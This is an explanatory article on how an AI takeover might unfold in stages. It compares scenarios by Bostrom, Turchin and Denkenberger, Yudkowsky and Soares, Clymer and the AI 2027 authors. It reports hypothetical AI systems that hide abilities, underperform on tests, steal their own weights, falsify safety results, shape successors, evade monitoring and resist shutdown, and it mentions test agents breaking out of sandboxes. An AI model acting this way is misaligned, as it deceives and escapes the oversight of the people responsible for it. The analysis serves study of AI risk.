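# How an AI takeover might unfold in stages: hidden self-improvement, covert spread and the building of influence

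## What is meant by an AI takeover in stages?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. Some writers on AI risk imagine it as a single sudden act, but many describe a sequence in which each step makes the next one easier. A common version has three stages. The first is hidden self-improvement, in which a system becomes more capable, or helps a successor become more capable, without its developers knowing. The second is covert spread, in which the system comes to run on machines that its developers do not control or know about. The third is building influence, in which the system gains money, human helpers, access, or control of devices that it can use for its own ends.

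A hypothetical example shows how the stages would fit together. A company has an AI system that writes most of its software and helps train its next model. The system is misaligned, meaning it pursues a goal its developers did not intend, and it scores somewhat lower than it could on tests of its abilities. It also influences the training of its successor, which ends up sharing its goal and being more capable than anyone at the company believes. Some months later, a copy of the successor is running on rented servers abroad, under an account that no employee opened. The copy sells programming work under a false name, uses the income to rent more servers, and pays people who think they work for an ordinary start-up to sign contracts and receive deliveries. When an engineer eventually notices something odd in an old record, the company shuts down every machine it owns, but the copy keeps running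 on the rented servers.

Loss of control is a broader term than takeover. It means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. A program that spread from server to server and did little else would fit that description without having taken anything over.

### Models, agents and the machines they run on

A model such as the one behind ChatGPT is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Training sets these numbers, and inference means running the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run a copy, so companies that sell access to their best models usually keep the weights secret.

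On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, so it can carry out tasks over many steps. Tarsney (2025) describes the usual arrangement in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* A person gives an objective in ordinary language, the model makes a plan, and the surrounding software carries it out, with changes as results come back. Developers often test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate them from other systems.

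Copying a model is much easier than running it. A model's weights are stored in files. A trillion weights, at one byte each, take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized external drive. To run the model at a useful speed, a computer needs most of that terabyte in fast memory, close to specialised chips. An ordinary laptop has perhaps sixteen gigabytes of memory, about a sixtieth of a terabyte. Small models do run on laptops, but a copy of a very large one on a home computer is of little use until its holder finds suitable machines and a way to keep paying for them.

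The agent's tools and the model's weights also tend to be in different places. The agent software sends text to a data centre, which runs inference and sends text back. An agent that escapes its sandbox can therefore reach other people's computers while the weights stay in the data centre, and a developer who notices can stop the agent by cutting off inference. The developer would lose that option if the model copied its own weights out of the developer's control, known as self-exfiltration, and the copy had hardware to run on.

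### Why there would be stages at all

The stages come in this order because developers can retrain, restrict or stop a system while it is in their laboratory. If its goals conflict with theirs, an open bid for control would probably fail, and the developers would learn from it what to fix. Thorstad (2026), a critic of takeover arguments, grants in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a system aiming to disempower humans would hardly serve its goals by announcing them.

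In a simple model, let *c* be the value the system places on continuing to cooperate, *V* the value it places on a successful takeover, and zero the value of being shut down. If an open takeover attempt succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise ends in shutdown, its expected value is *pV*, which exceeds *c* only when *p* is greater than *c/V*. If *V* is 100 and *c* is 10, the system does better by cooperating until its chance of success exceeds 10%. Each stage raises *p*, because a more capable system is harder to outwit, one that runs in many places is harder to switch off, and one with money and helpers can replace what it loses.

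The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) illustrates that threshold in *The Superintelligent Will* with an agent whose only aim is to calculate the decimals of pi. The agent might serve people well as long as cooperation produced the most decimals. Once it expected to calculate more decimals by destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

By the same calculation, a system would not wait if its developers were about to retrain or replace it, because *c* would fall towards zero and even a poor chance would be worth taking. Clumsy early attempts are therefore compatible with the theory. The theory is hard to test because a misaligned system that is waiting may behave just as well as an aligned one.

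### The argument from instrumental goals

All of this assumes that a system would have some reason to resist people. The best-known explanation for why a machine built for harmless work might seek survival or resources is that these are instrumental goals, which are sought because they help with many other goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

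Omohundro's standard example is a chess robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, the robot resists anyone who tries to unplug it, breaks into other machines to copy itself, and steals resources, all for the sake of chess. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) states the reasoning as conditionals. If the robot's goal is to play good chess, it should try to stay on, because it can't play when it is off. If more resources, more copies or better algorithms would mean more or better chess, it should try to get those too, and it should resist any change to the goal. These aims closely match the takeover stages: better algorithms correspond to hidden self-improvement, copies to covert distribution, and resources to building influence, while the aim of staying on supplies the motive for secrecy.

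Bostrom generalised the point beyond chess, and Tarsney set out the further assumptions needed to conclude that it leads to catastrophe. The combined argument is as follows.

1. Advanced AI systems will have goals and will choose the actions that they expect to serve them.
2. For a very wide range of goals, survival, an unchanged goal, greater ability and more resources all raise the chance of success.
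3. Capable systems will therefore tend to seek these things, whatever their final goals, unless something counteracts the tendency.
4. Before deploying a system, developers cannot be very confident that they have trained the tendency out of it.
5. A system with superhuman abilities that sought power would put humanity in danger.
6. So building such systems carries a risk of catastrophe, takeover included.

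The fourth premise relies on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. On that view, making a system more intelligent does not by itself make it kinder.

Tarsney formalises the second premise by modelling the agent's choices as a branching tree that ends in a set of outcomes, and its final goal as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number. The numbers are drawn at random, in a way that favours no outcome in advance and rules out no assignment. Roughly, an instrumental goal is convergent if an agent with such a random final goal is more likely than not to pursue it. For example, if shutdown leads to one of ten outcomes and staying on lets the agent choose any of the other nine, the agent does better by staying on in nine cases out of ten, because each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite.

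Tarsney also proves that in many situations, no notion of power that could count as a convergent goal will rank the agent's options. The theory then predicts nothing unless we know the agent's goals. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Bostrom had already made similar qualifications. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for more intelligence, one without cheap technology may find extra resources not worth the cost, and powerful rivals complicate all of this. His clearest case is a superintelligence with no rivals. The argument is therefore weakest at the start of the staged scenario, when the system has limited ability, is under observation and is far from absolute power.

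### The reply from evolution

Many scientists see this scenario as human psychology projected onto machines. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," the psychologist Steven Pinker writes in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay from the late 2010s. He argues that human intelligence comes with a desire to dominate rivals and amass resources because it evolved through natural selection, a competitive process, and that engineers need not build that desire into AI. The neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, made a similar argument in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They wrote that AI systems never needed a survival instinct because they did not go through natural selection. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet the females do not seek dominance. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We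 Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that such stories reveal more about people than about language models.

This is a good reply to the fear, familiar from films, that a machine will wake up wanting to rule. It does not address the argument above, which does not rely on any instinct. Bostrom's paper opens with a warning against reading human motives into machines. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, made this point to LeCun and Zador in a public exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a toy world in which an agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human in that world has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The agent's best strategy then includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave it a fear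 of death.

LeCun answered that the robot's reason to survive ends when the coffee arrives. He said that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that developers could add new terms to the objective when bad behaviour appeared. If that failed, he argued, the machine would still be open to physical attack, and a second machine designed solely to stop it would win. Zador added that killing people is a poor plan for any robot that could face retaliation. Russell replied that companies put wrong objectives into powerful systems all the time, and cited Facebook's past practice of maximising clicks, which LeCun had just said the company had abandoned.

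LeCun's point about the coffee has some force, since many real tasks do end. Bostrom had considered an agent told to make exactly 32 paperclips. It could keep gathering resources to recheck its count, but only if it gave up nothing it valued by doing so, and using computing time usually means giving something up. LeCun also held that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones, a claim that experiments can test. By then the debate had shifted from instincts to engineering. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and was moderating, thought the disagreement was about whether people can handle imperfectly specified values. He suspected that a 99.9 per cent chance of success would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell.

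Thorstad's objection is harder to answer than the one from evolution. He argues that even if power would help agents achieve many of their goals, they may not pursue it, because they have other goals too. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The case for a takeover requires the stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds no good argument for it. The usual examples of goals going wrong in training, such as an agent that learned to hoard keys instead of opening chests, mostly involve very simple systems, whereas language models can interpret what people mean fairly well. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

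That last piece of evidence is weak, because a model may act differently during a long task with tools than its answers to questions about its conduct suggest. But Thorstad does identify a real logical gap. The argument from instrumental goals gives a reason to look for certain behaviour in AI systems, but no way to predict how much of it there will be.

### Ability, tendency and event

Discussions of AI takeover often confuse claims about ability, tendency and events. Ability is what a system can do when someone sets it the task. Tendency is what it does without being told to, how often, and under what conditions. An event is something a system has done outside a test. If a model copies itself in an experiment because it was instructed to, the experiment shows that it can copy itself, but not whether it would do so without being told. If a model cheats in one of a hundred contrived trials,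 it has some tendency to cheat under those conditions, but someone still has to find out how common such conditions are in ordinary use.

Pinker's essay makes claims about tendency, ability and events. Its claim about tendency is that intelligence is not the same as desire. Its claim about ability is that an AI system without human cooperation would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". It also reports that no program had yet made a move towards taking over the lab. The claim about desire depends on the argument already given, but the other two can become outdated. People now routinely connect models to browsers and other companies' services, so "brain in a vat" describes an agent poorly, even if Pinker is still right that no AI system could build its own chip factories without human help.

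Two assessments from early 2026 show why the labels matter. The International AI Safety Report judged that AI systems could not yet create loss-of-control scenarios, according to Computer Weekly. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, studied the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), that these agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The two findings are compatible because a small group of unauthorised agents that a company can still find and stop is far short of a system that nobody can stop. Neither finding reports that a rogue deployment or a loss of control has occurred.

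In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a test hacked the real servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were meant to be in sandboxes. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He blamed badly designed sandboxes and called such incidents "totally preventable". He may well be right about prevention, but his remark is a weaker answer to the argument from instrumental goals, because Omohundro's chess robot was also doing what its makers asked.

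## Which stages have been proposed, and where do the accounts agree?

The three stages simplify several longer sequences that writers on AI risk have published since 2014. Those sequences have a lot in common but differ on when the system becomes much more intelligent than people and whether it ever needs to leave its developers' machines.

### Bostrom's four phases

The best-known sequence, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), has four phases. Bostrom supposes that a machine superintelligence wants to seize power in a world where it has no peers, and he discusses why it would want to in a later chapter.

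1. In the pre-criticality phase, researchers build a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own intelligence. At first the programmers do most of the work.
2. In the recursive self-improvement phase, the system becomes better at designing AI than the programmers are. Each improvement then also improves the thing that is doing the improving, and the system ends up far more intelligent than people.
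3. In the covert preparation phase, it makes a long-term plan, hides how capable it has become and pretends to be docile. If its developers have confined it, it gets out. It spreads over the internet to gain hardware, and it acquires money, human helpers or control of machines.
4. In the overt implementation phase, it is strong enough to do without secrecy and pursues its goals openly. It may begin by eliminating anything that could oppose it.

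Covert spread and building influence both belong to Bostrom's third phase. Hidden self-improvement is harder to place because he mentions concealment only in that phase, after the system has become superintelligent. Developers could therefore see the self-improvement in the second phase and welcome it.

Bostrom also lists six strategically important tasks, and says that a system has a "superpower" if it is good enough at one of them. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 reading-group summary of the chapter, this means that its ability must substantially exceed that of the rest of civilisation combined.

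| Superpower | What the system could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Recruiting human supporters, talking its keepers into releasing it, and swaying states and organisations |
| Hacking | Escaping confinement, taking money and computing power, and seizing infrastructure or military robots |
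| Technology research | Creating weapons and surveillance systems, and eventually colonising space |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to buy influence, services and hardware |

A system would not need all six at the start. With intelligence amplification, it could develop the other five. With strategizing alone, it could arrange for human researchers to make it more intelligent, which is close to what happens in some later scenarios. Bostrom also thought the system would need very little ability to act in the physical world at first, and that one compliant human accomplice would probably be enough to complete the covert preparation phase.

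All of this assumes that much greater intelligence brings much greater power. Bostrom's evidence is that a fairly small improvement in the brain gave humans their dominance over other animals. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected that a much larger increase in brain size came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Davis suggested that a superintelligence might compare to a person as an elephant does to a mouse, not as a person does to a mouse. His objection is strongest against the fourth phase, in which the system has to defeat everyone at once, and weaker against scenarios in which people hand power to the system.

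### A system only slightly better than its guards

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Turchin and Denkenberger started from the account given by Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and looked more closely at its middle. They focused on "young AI", a system that is more capable than most humans but well short of superintelligence. Such a system is already improving itself but still has to fight for its survival.

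One account divides the period before an AI has the power to take over into four stages. Seed AI is the earliest stage of self-improvement, probably with human help. The treacherous turn is the moment when the system rebels against its creators. A jailed AI has rebelled but is still under its creators' control, and a hidden AI has escaped onto the internet but cannot yet take over. Some of these stages might not happen.

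In Turchin and Denkenberger's account, the system turns against its developers much earlier than in Bostrom's, where it waits until it is strong. They even list, among possible catastrophes, a confined AI that causes a disaster in order to escape. Rebelling that early makes sense only if the system can keep the rebellion secret, or if it expects its developers to replace it soon. Their account is still more useful than Bostrom's to anyone looking for evidence, because a system only slightly more capable than the people guarding it will probably make mistakes they can see.

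### Three scenarios from 2025

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two founders of the field of AI safety, tell the story of a fictional AI system called Sable in three chapters: "Realization", "Expansion" and "Ascension". SuperSummary's study guide to the book summarizes the plot.

In "Realization", Sable's developer runs it overnight on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, to test how well it solves math problems. Sable uses most of the run to gain knowledge and refine its own thinking, and it begins to reason in ways the company's monitoring cannot follow. According to the passages collected in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem when the book came out, but does not because a proof would attract too much attention. Sable also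 influences its next round of training so that later copies will share its plan.

In "Expansion", the company sells Sable to other businesses. Sable steals its own weights, an eight-terabyte file, and gets hold of 2,000 GPUs to run them on. It tries to make itself much more intelligent but, like its developers, does not know how to build a smarter system that keeps its current goals. So it gathers money, human helpers and robots instead. It replaces the company's next product with a version of its own design, sabotages rival AI projects and causes a pandemic that leaves people dependent on it. In "Ascension", three years after leaving the laboratory, it finally understands itself well enough to redesign itself and become superintelligent. Recursive self-improvement, which is Bostrom's second phase, therefore comes near the end of this story.

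*How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, a February 2025 story by the AI safety researcher Clymer, stays closer to Bostrom's order. With its developers' encouragement, a model called U3 goes from doing research at ten times the speed of a top human expert to twenty times, and within weeks to a hundred times. U3's goals change without the developers' knowledge, but it has no reason to hurry because they are already giving it what it wants most, more intelligence. It then takes control of the company's data centres, falsifies the results of safety research and lets foreign spies take a copy of it. From one of the spies' servers it reaches the internet, where it earns money and assembles the equivalent of about 10,000 high-end AI chips. It goes on to set up front companies, provoke a war between the United States and China, and release engineered pathogens.

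*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, describes a fictional company that deliberately automates its own research. Its model Agent-1 helps it make algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it otherwise would, and Agent-2 helps it go three times as fast. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped and wanted to survive, it might be able to break into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. The tests measure only its abilities, and Agent-2 does not escape in the story. Chinese spies steal its weights, and the company notices the theft as it happens.

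Later in *AI 2027*, a misaligned successor shapes the next model to share its goals, and the new model gains power mainly because the company and the government come to rely on it. The story splits into two endings after staff find evidence of the misalignment. In one, the company carries on and the AI systems take over. In the other, the company restricts the system and switches to models that are easier to monitor.

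### How the sequences compare

| Account | Hidden self-improvement | Covert distribution | Building influence | What it adds, omits or reorders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Recursive self-improvement, with concealment from the third phase on | Part of covert preparation | Part of covert preparation | Adds a phase before the three stages and an open bid for power after them |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Seed AI | The move from jailed AI to hidden AI | Hidden AI | Adds a rebellion before the escape; allows for skipped stages |
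| Yudkowsky and Soares | "Realization", on a limited scale | Start of "Expansion" | Rest of "Expansion" | Moves the largest gain in intelligence to "Ascension", after the other stages |
| Clymer | Inside the company, which sees the gains but not the change in goals | The company's data centres, then foreign agencies, then hidden clusters | Income, front companies and deception of governments | Adds control of the developer before the escape, and rival AI systems |
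| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Known to the company but mostly secret from the public | Largely absent, though a foreign state steals an earlier model | Growing reliance by the company and the government | Omits the escape; adds a race between countries |

In every account, the system first becomes more capable on its developers' hardware and with their help. People keep helping afterwards, usually without knowing it, by installing the system, working for it or copying it to new places. The accounts also agree that a system has good reason to avoid an open fight until it expects to win, although Turchin and Denkenberger allow for one that fights earlier.

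The accounts differ on what is hidden from developers in the first stage. Sable hides an ability by choosing not to prove a theorem that it could prove. In Clymer's scenario and in *AI 2027*, the developers know that their systems are improving quickly, but not that the systems' goals have changed. A company that only checked whether its models were more capable than they appeared could therefore miss the change in goals in both of these scenarios.

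The agreement among these five accounts is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Turchin and Denkenberger built theirs on the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In his book, Bostrom thanks Yudkowsky and reproduces one of Yudkowsky's scenarios. Clymer thanks Kokotajlo and Larsen for conversations that inspired his story.

### Forecasts and illustrations

*AI 2027* is the only one of the five that gives a dated forecast of the whole process. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it their best guess, but they had more confidence in their account of 2025 and 2026, which extends existing trends, than in what follows, when AI systems greatly speed up AI research. Their median guess was that during 2027 AI systems would go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at all tasks. They thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

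Bostrom warns against fixating on the details of any scenario, which he says are unknowable and serve only as illustration. His more abstract prediction is that a superintelligence without peers or effective safety measures would probably rearrange the Earth's resources to suit its goals. Any plan that a human can think of gives only a lower limit on how quickly it could do so, because the system could probably find a better one. Clymer calls his story "my worst nightmare" and says that he does not expect progress to be so fast or so hard to control. In the story, the pathogens are spreading by the middle of 2026. Nothing of the kind had happened by then, but he never offered the date as a forecast, so this is only weak evidence about whether he has the stages in the right order.

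Yudkowsky and Soares are very sure of the ending but unsure of almost everything before it. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, they point out that a story can be plausible at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. If a scenario depends on ten independent guesses, each 80% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. They argue that the outcome can still be easier to predict than the route, because many routes lead to it. Adler, in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains this with the book's distinction between hard calls and easy calls. Predicting that an ice cube in a glass of water will melt is an easy call, even though nobody can predict how every molecule will move.

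Having many routes to the ending makes it more likely only if the routes can fail separately. If they all assume that a superintelligent system would defeat humanity in a conflict, and that assumption is wrong, they all fail. *Why did you pick this setup?* seems to accept this. It says that the case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, and that the authors chose this story because it was "plausible and easy to write".

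TakeOverBench's *AI takes over by self-improving* presents self-improvement leading to autonomy, resources and influence as one of many ways a takeover could happen. The website, which tracks dangerous capabilities, claims only that such scenarios become possible once AI systems have certain abilities. That claim is more modest than a prediction of how events will unfold, and easier to test.

### Self-improvement and escape

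The order of self-improvement and escape affects where people might catch the process. If Bostrom or Clymer is right, the decisive change happens inside the developer's data centres, and whatever gets out is already far more capable than the people looking for it. If events went more like the Sable story, the escaped system would be limited for years. It would have to earn money, hide and rely on people, any of which could give it away. METR's model of autonomous replication leaves out the first stage and covers what would happen once copies were loose.

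Sable has to wait because a system that cares about its current goals must solve its own alignment problem before it can safely build a smarter successor. Bostrom's four phases include no such delay. The obstacle is worth taking seriously, but it would matter less to a system that did not mind its goals changing a little, or to one whose developers were already upgrading it.

The stories also suggest that a system that left early would give up most of the hardware it could use to improve itself, so it would do better to stay for as long as its developers suspected nothing. Sable has 200,000 GPUs during the overnight test and 2,000 after it steals its weights. Clymer's U3 keeps its outside clusters small to avoid attention and uses them for things like trading and talking to people, while it does much of its other work in the company's data centres.

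*AI 2027* takes this reasoning furthest. If a company and a government depend on the system and believe a foreign rival is close behind, they may not want to switch it off, even though they could. The system then gets much of the protection it would have gained by escaping, and it keeps its hardware.

Escaping from a laboratory would not be enough for a takeover. Adler quotes the writer Timothy B. Lee, who is sceptical of catastrophic AI risk but fully agrees that an AI system will probably copy itself out of a laboratory at some point, spread across the internet and do significant damage. Lee doubts that it could cause human extinction, partly because he doubts that being so intelligent makes such a difference, which is close to Davis's objection to Bostrom. Because Lee expects an escape and the takeover scenarios include one, a confirmed escape would not settle which is right.

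### How long the stages last

Bostrom expects the self-improvement phase to be short because of how he thinks intelligence grows. He treats the speed of progress as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do the work, the effort grows only as fast as they can hire staff and buy computers. After what Bostrom calls the crossover point, most of the effort comes from the system itself, so the effort grows as the system becomes more intelligent.

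The pace of growth then depends on recalcitrance. If effort is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If improvements become harder to find at the same rate as intelligence rises, intelligence grows at a steady pace. If improvements become easier to find, growth is faster than exponential. *Superintelligence 6*, another summary from the reading group, says Bostrom thought recalcitrance was likely to fall and concluded that the takeoff would be fast or medium, which in his terms means anything from minutes to years.

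Kokotajlo and colleagues include a limit that is easy to miss in the equation. If ordinary research would run out of improvements to a certain kind of model after five to ten years, AI systems that made research a hundred times faster would reach the same limit in about 18 to 37 days, and progress would then level off. U3 also levels off, at about a thousand times the speed of a human expert, and from then on whoever has the most chips has the advantage.

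The later stages take longer, partly because they involve the physical world. U3 thinks very quickly, but many of its laboratory experiments take days. Sable needs months to build up money and helpers, and more than two years pass between its escape and its final redesign. Yudkowsky and Soares made this part slow on purpose. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they write that the company could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have gone straight from the start of "Realization" to "Ascension". That would have left almost no stage of building influence. Turchin and Denkenberger allow for anything from weeks to years between the first self-improvement and the end of the hidden stage.

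### One system or many

Bostrom's sequence begins with a single system that has no equals, which makes secrecy much easier. He compares this system with a human conspiracy. If sixty members of a group of a hundred seized power and shut out the rest, thirty-five of the sixty could then turn on the other twenty-five, and so on. Anyone could be shut out in the next round, so everyone has a reason to stick to the existing rules. Bostrom argues that a single unified agent would not have this problem.

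A real AI system may not be unified in that way. Companies run many copies of a model at once, and sharing weights does not guarantee that the copies share a plan. In the book, Sable's parts share memories as they think. AI in Context's 40-minute video retelling made Sable many separate copies because that is closer to how language models work now. The copies have to cooperate, but the story still ends in disaster. In Clymer's story, the developers take advantage of this separation by staging fake rebellions to see whether other copies of U3 report them. The method works until the copies can tell fake rebellions from real ones.

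Rival AI systems with different goals make a secret plan harder to carry out. In Clymer's story, some of them are loyal to their developers and warn that U3 may be misaligned. Officials ignore the warnings because they come from companies that would benefit from slowing the leader down. In *AI 2027*, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. With rivals that close, a misaligned system has a reason to act before it is ready, because waiting could mean losing to another AI system. Competition would shorten the hidden stages and could make them easier to detect.

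The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website defends having only one system as smart as Sable partly on the grounds that this is realistic. But one of the alternative openings in *Why did you pick this setup?* has no single leader and no breakthrough. AI systems gradually take on more of the economy's work, and people patch each problem as it appears, until one day the systems could push humanity aside if they acted together. These systems don't need to spread covertly, because customers have already installed them everywhere.

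## Could an AI become more capable without its developers noticing?

Hidden self-improvement can mean three things. A model may have an ability that its developers' tests fail to reveal. A system may use the developers' computers, without permission, to train itself or another model. Or it may influence how its developers train its successor, so that the next model has abilities or goals they did not choose.

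An unrevealed ability needs no extra computing power. Strictly speaking, it isn't an improvement, since the model stays the same and its developers simply underestimate it. Unauthorised training uses chips that other people in the company want, so somebody may notice they are in use. Influence over a successor needs no secret computers, because the developers order, pay for and watch the training run themselves, but fail to notice something about what goes into it. Clymer's story and *AI 2027* both rely mainly on this last route.

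### When growth explodes and when it fades

How much a system could gain in secret depends partly on how self-improvement would work in the open. Bostrom models the rate of improvement as optimization power (the effort put in) divided by recalcitrance (the difficulty of further gains). Suppose a system has an ability score of 100 and does all the work of improving itself, so the effort equals its score. If recalcitrance is 10, it gains 100 ÷ 10 = 10 points in the first month.

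If recalcitrance stays at 10, the system gains 11 points in the second month, because its score is now 110, and it keeps growing by 10% a month. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to the score, it reaches 20 when the score reaches 200, and the system still gains 10 points a month. If recalcitrance rises with the square of the score, it reaches 40 at a score of 200, and the monthly gain falls by half to 5.

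| Recalcitrance | Start | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10 | 100 | 314 | 985 | 3,091 |
| Rises in proportion to the score | 100 | 220 | 340 | 460 |
| Rises with the square of the score | 100 | 186 | 243 | 288 |

More generally, if recalcitrance grows as the score raised to a power *k*, the monthly gain is proportional to the score raised to the power 1 − *k*. Monthly gains grow if *k* is below 1, stay the same if it is 1, and shrink if it is above 1. Nobody knows the value of *k* for AI research, and it may well change as researchers exhaust one approach and find another.

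The example also shows why a purely secret programme would be slow. In the first row, the system's ability grows by 10% a month when all of its effort goes into improvement. If the system could divert only 1% of that effort to a secret project, the project would add about 0.1% a month. At that rate, doubling the system's ability would take about 58 years, compared with a little over seven months under the open programme. A system seeking greater ability would do far better to help with the open programme.

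### Ways to improve, and what gets in the way

Bostrom's relation treats ability as a single number. In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin (2018) breaks self-improvement into levels, from hardware up to the system's final goal, and guesses how much a system might gain at many of them.

| Level | Examples and guessed gains | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
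| Hardware | Faster processors, 2 to 5 times; more machines or specialised chips, 100 to 1,000 times | Cost, heat and access to chip factories |
| Learning | Reading, experiments, practice against copies, better ways of learning; thousands to millions of times | Real experiments take time |
| Rewriting code | Debugging, 2 times; new subprograms, 10 times; rewriting the core, 100 times | A mistake may crash the system |
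| Goals | Better intermediate goals, 1,000 times | The final goal may drift |
| More AI systems | Copies or simpler helpers, 1,000 times | Copies may turn on each other |

Turchin's guesses for a system that starts at about human level multiply to roughly 10³³, a figure he says nobody should take as a meaningful prediction. His more cautious estimate assumes about thirty separate improvements that each double the system's ability, which gives 2³⁰, or just over a billion. This estimate is also fragile, because if each improvement added only 20%, all thirty together would multiply ability by about 240. The estimate also requires the improvements to be independent, so that gains from one don't reduce gains from another. As support, Turchin cites computer chess, where the effects of adding processors and speeding them up multiply.

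The difficulties Turchin lists are more useful for judging whether improvement could stay hidden. One is that a system that surpasses people runs out of tasks of known difficulty, so it no longer has a good way to tell how much better it has become. Another is that testing takes longer as the system grows more complex. He reports that a programmer needs more than 10,000 games, about a day's work for a home computer, to show that a new version of a chess program is 1% better than the old one. Even that may be too few, because in 10,000 games without draws between equal players, luck alone typically shifts the number of wins by about 50, which is as large as the improvement in his example. Halving the improvement would quadruple the number of games needed.

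Developers could easily miss a very small gain, but the system would need to run many tests to confirm it, and those tests would use computing power and leave records.

A program that alters its own code while running may crash, so it is safer to alter a copy. The original then has to check that the copy is better, keeps the same goal and will not resist being switched off, which is a small alignment problem. This obstacle delays Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. Turchin reasons that a system indifferent to risk would skip recursive self-improvement if its chance of taking over as it is exceeds its chance of taking over after improving, multiplied by its chance of surviving the process. With a 30% chance now, an 80% chance afterwards and a one-in-three chance of survival, it should not try to improve itself, because 80% of one third is about 27%.

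A confined system has even fewer options. It cannot add hardware, make many copies of itself or read the whole internet, and it may not have access to its own code. Turchin thinks it would do best by learning better general rules for thinking, and guesses that this and ordinary learning could raise its ability by a factor of 10 to 1,000. He wrote in 2018, before large language models, and gives little evidence for that range. He also points out that a system working with its developers would improve faster than one hiding from them, and suggests treating a company and its AI systems as a single self-improving system.

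### How much AI research AI now does

That description fits the leading AI companies of 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September, gives a broader measure. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, which is a practical way to sort a huge amount of work but a poor safeguard if those same models might be hiding something.

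Research output does not necessarily grow as fast as the amount of code written. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed, and Kwa noted that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had.

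Faster researchers do not speed up progress by the same factor either, because they still have to wait for experiments to run. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that the pace would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. If the same relation held at higher speeds, researchers working forty times as fast would make progress nearly five times as fast.

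The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4.

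METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that this might change. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

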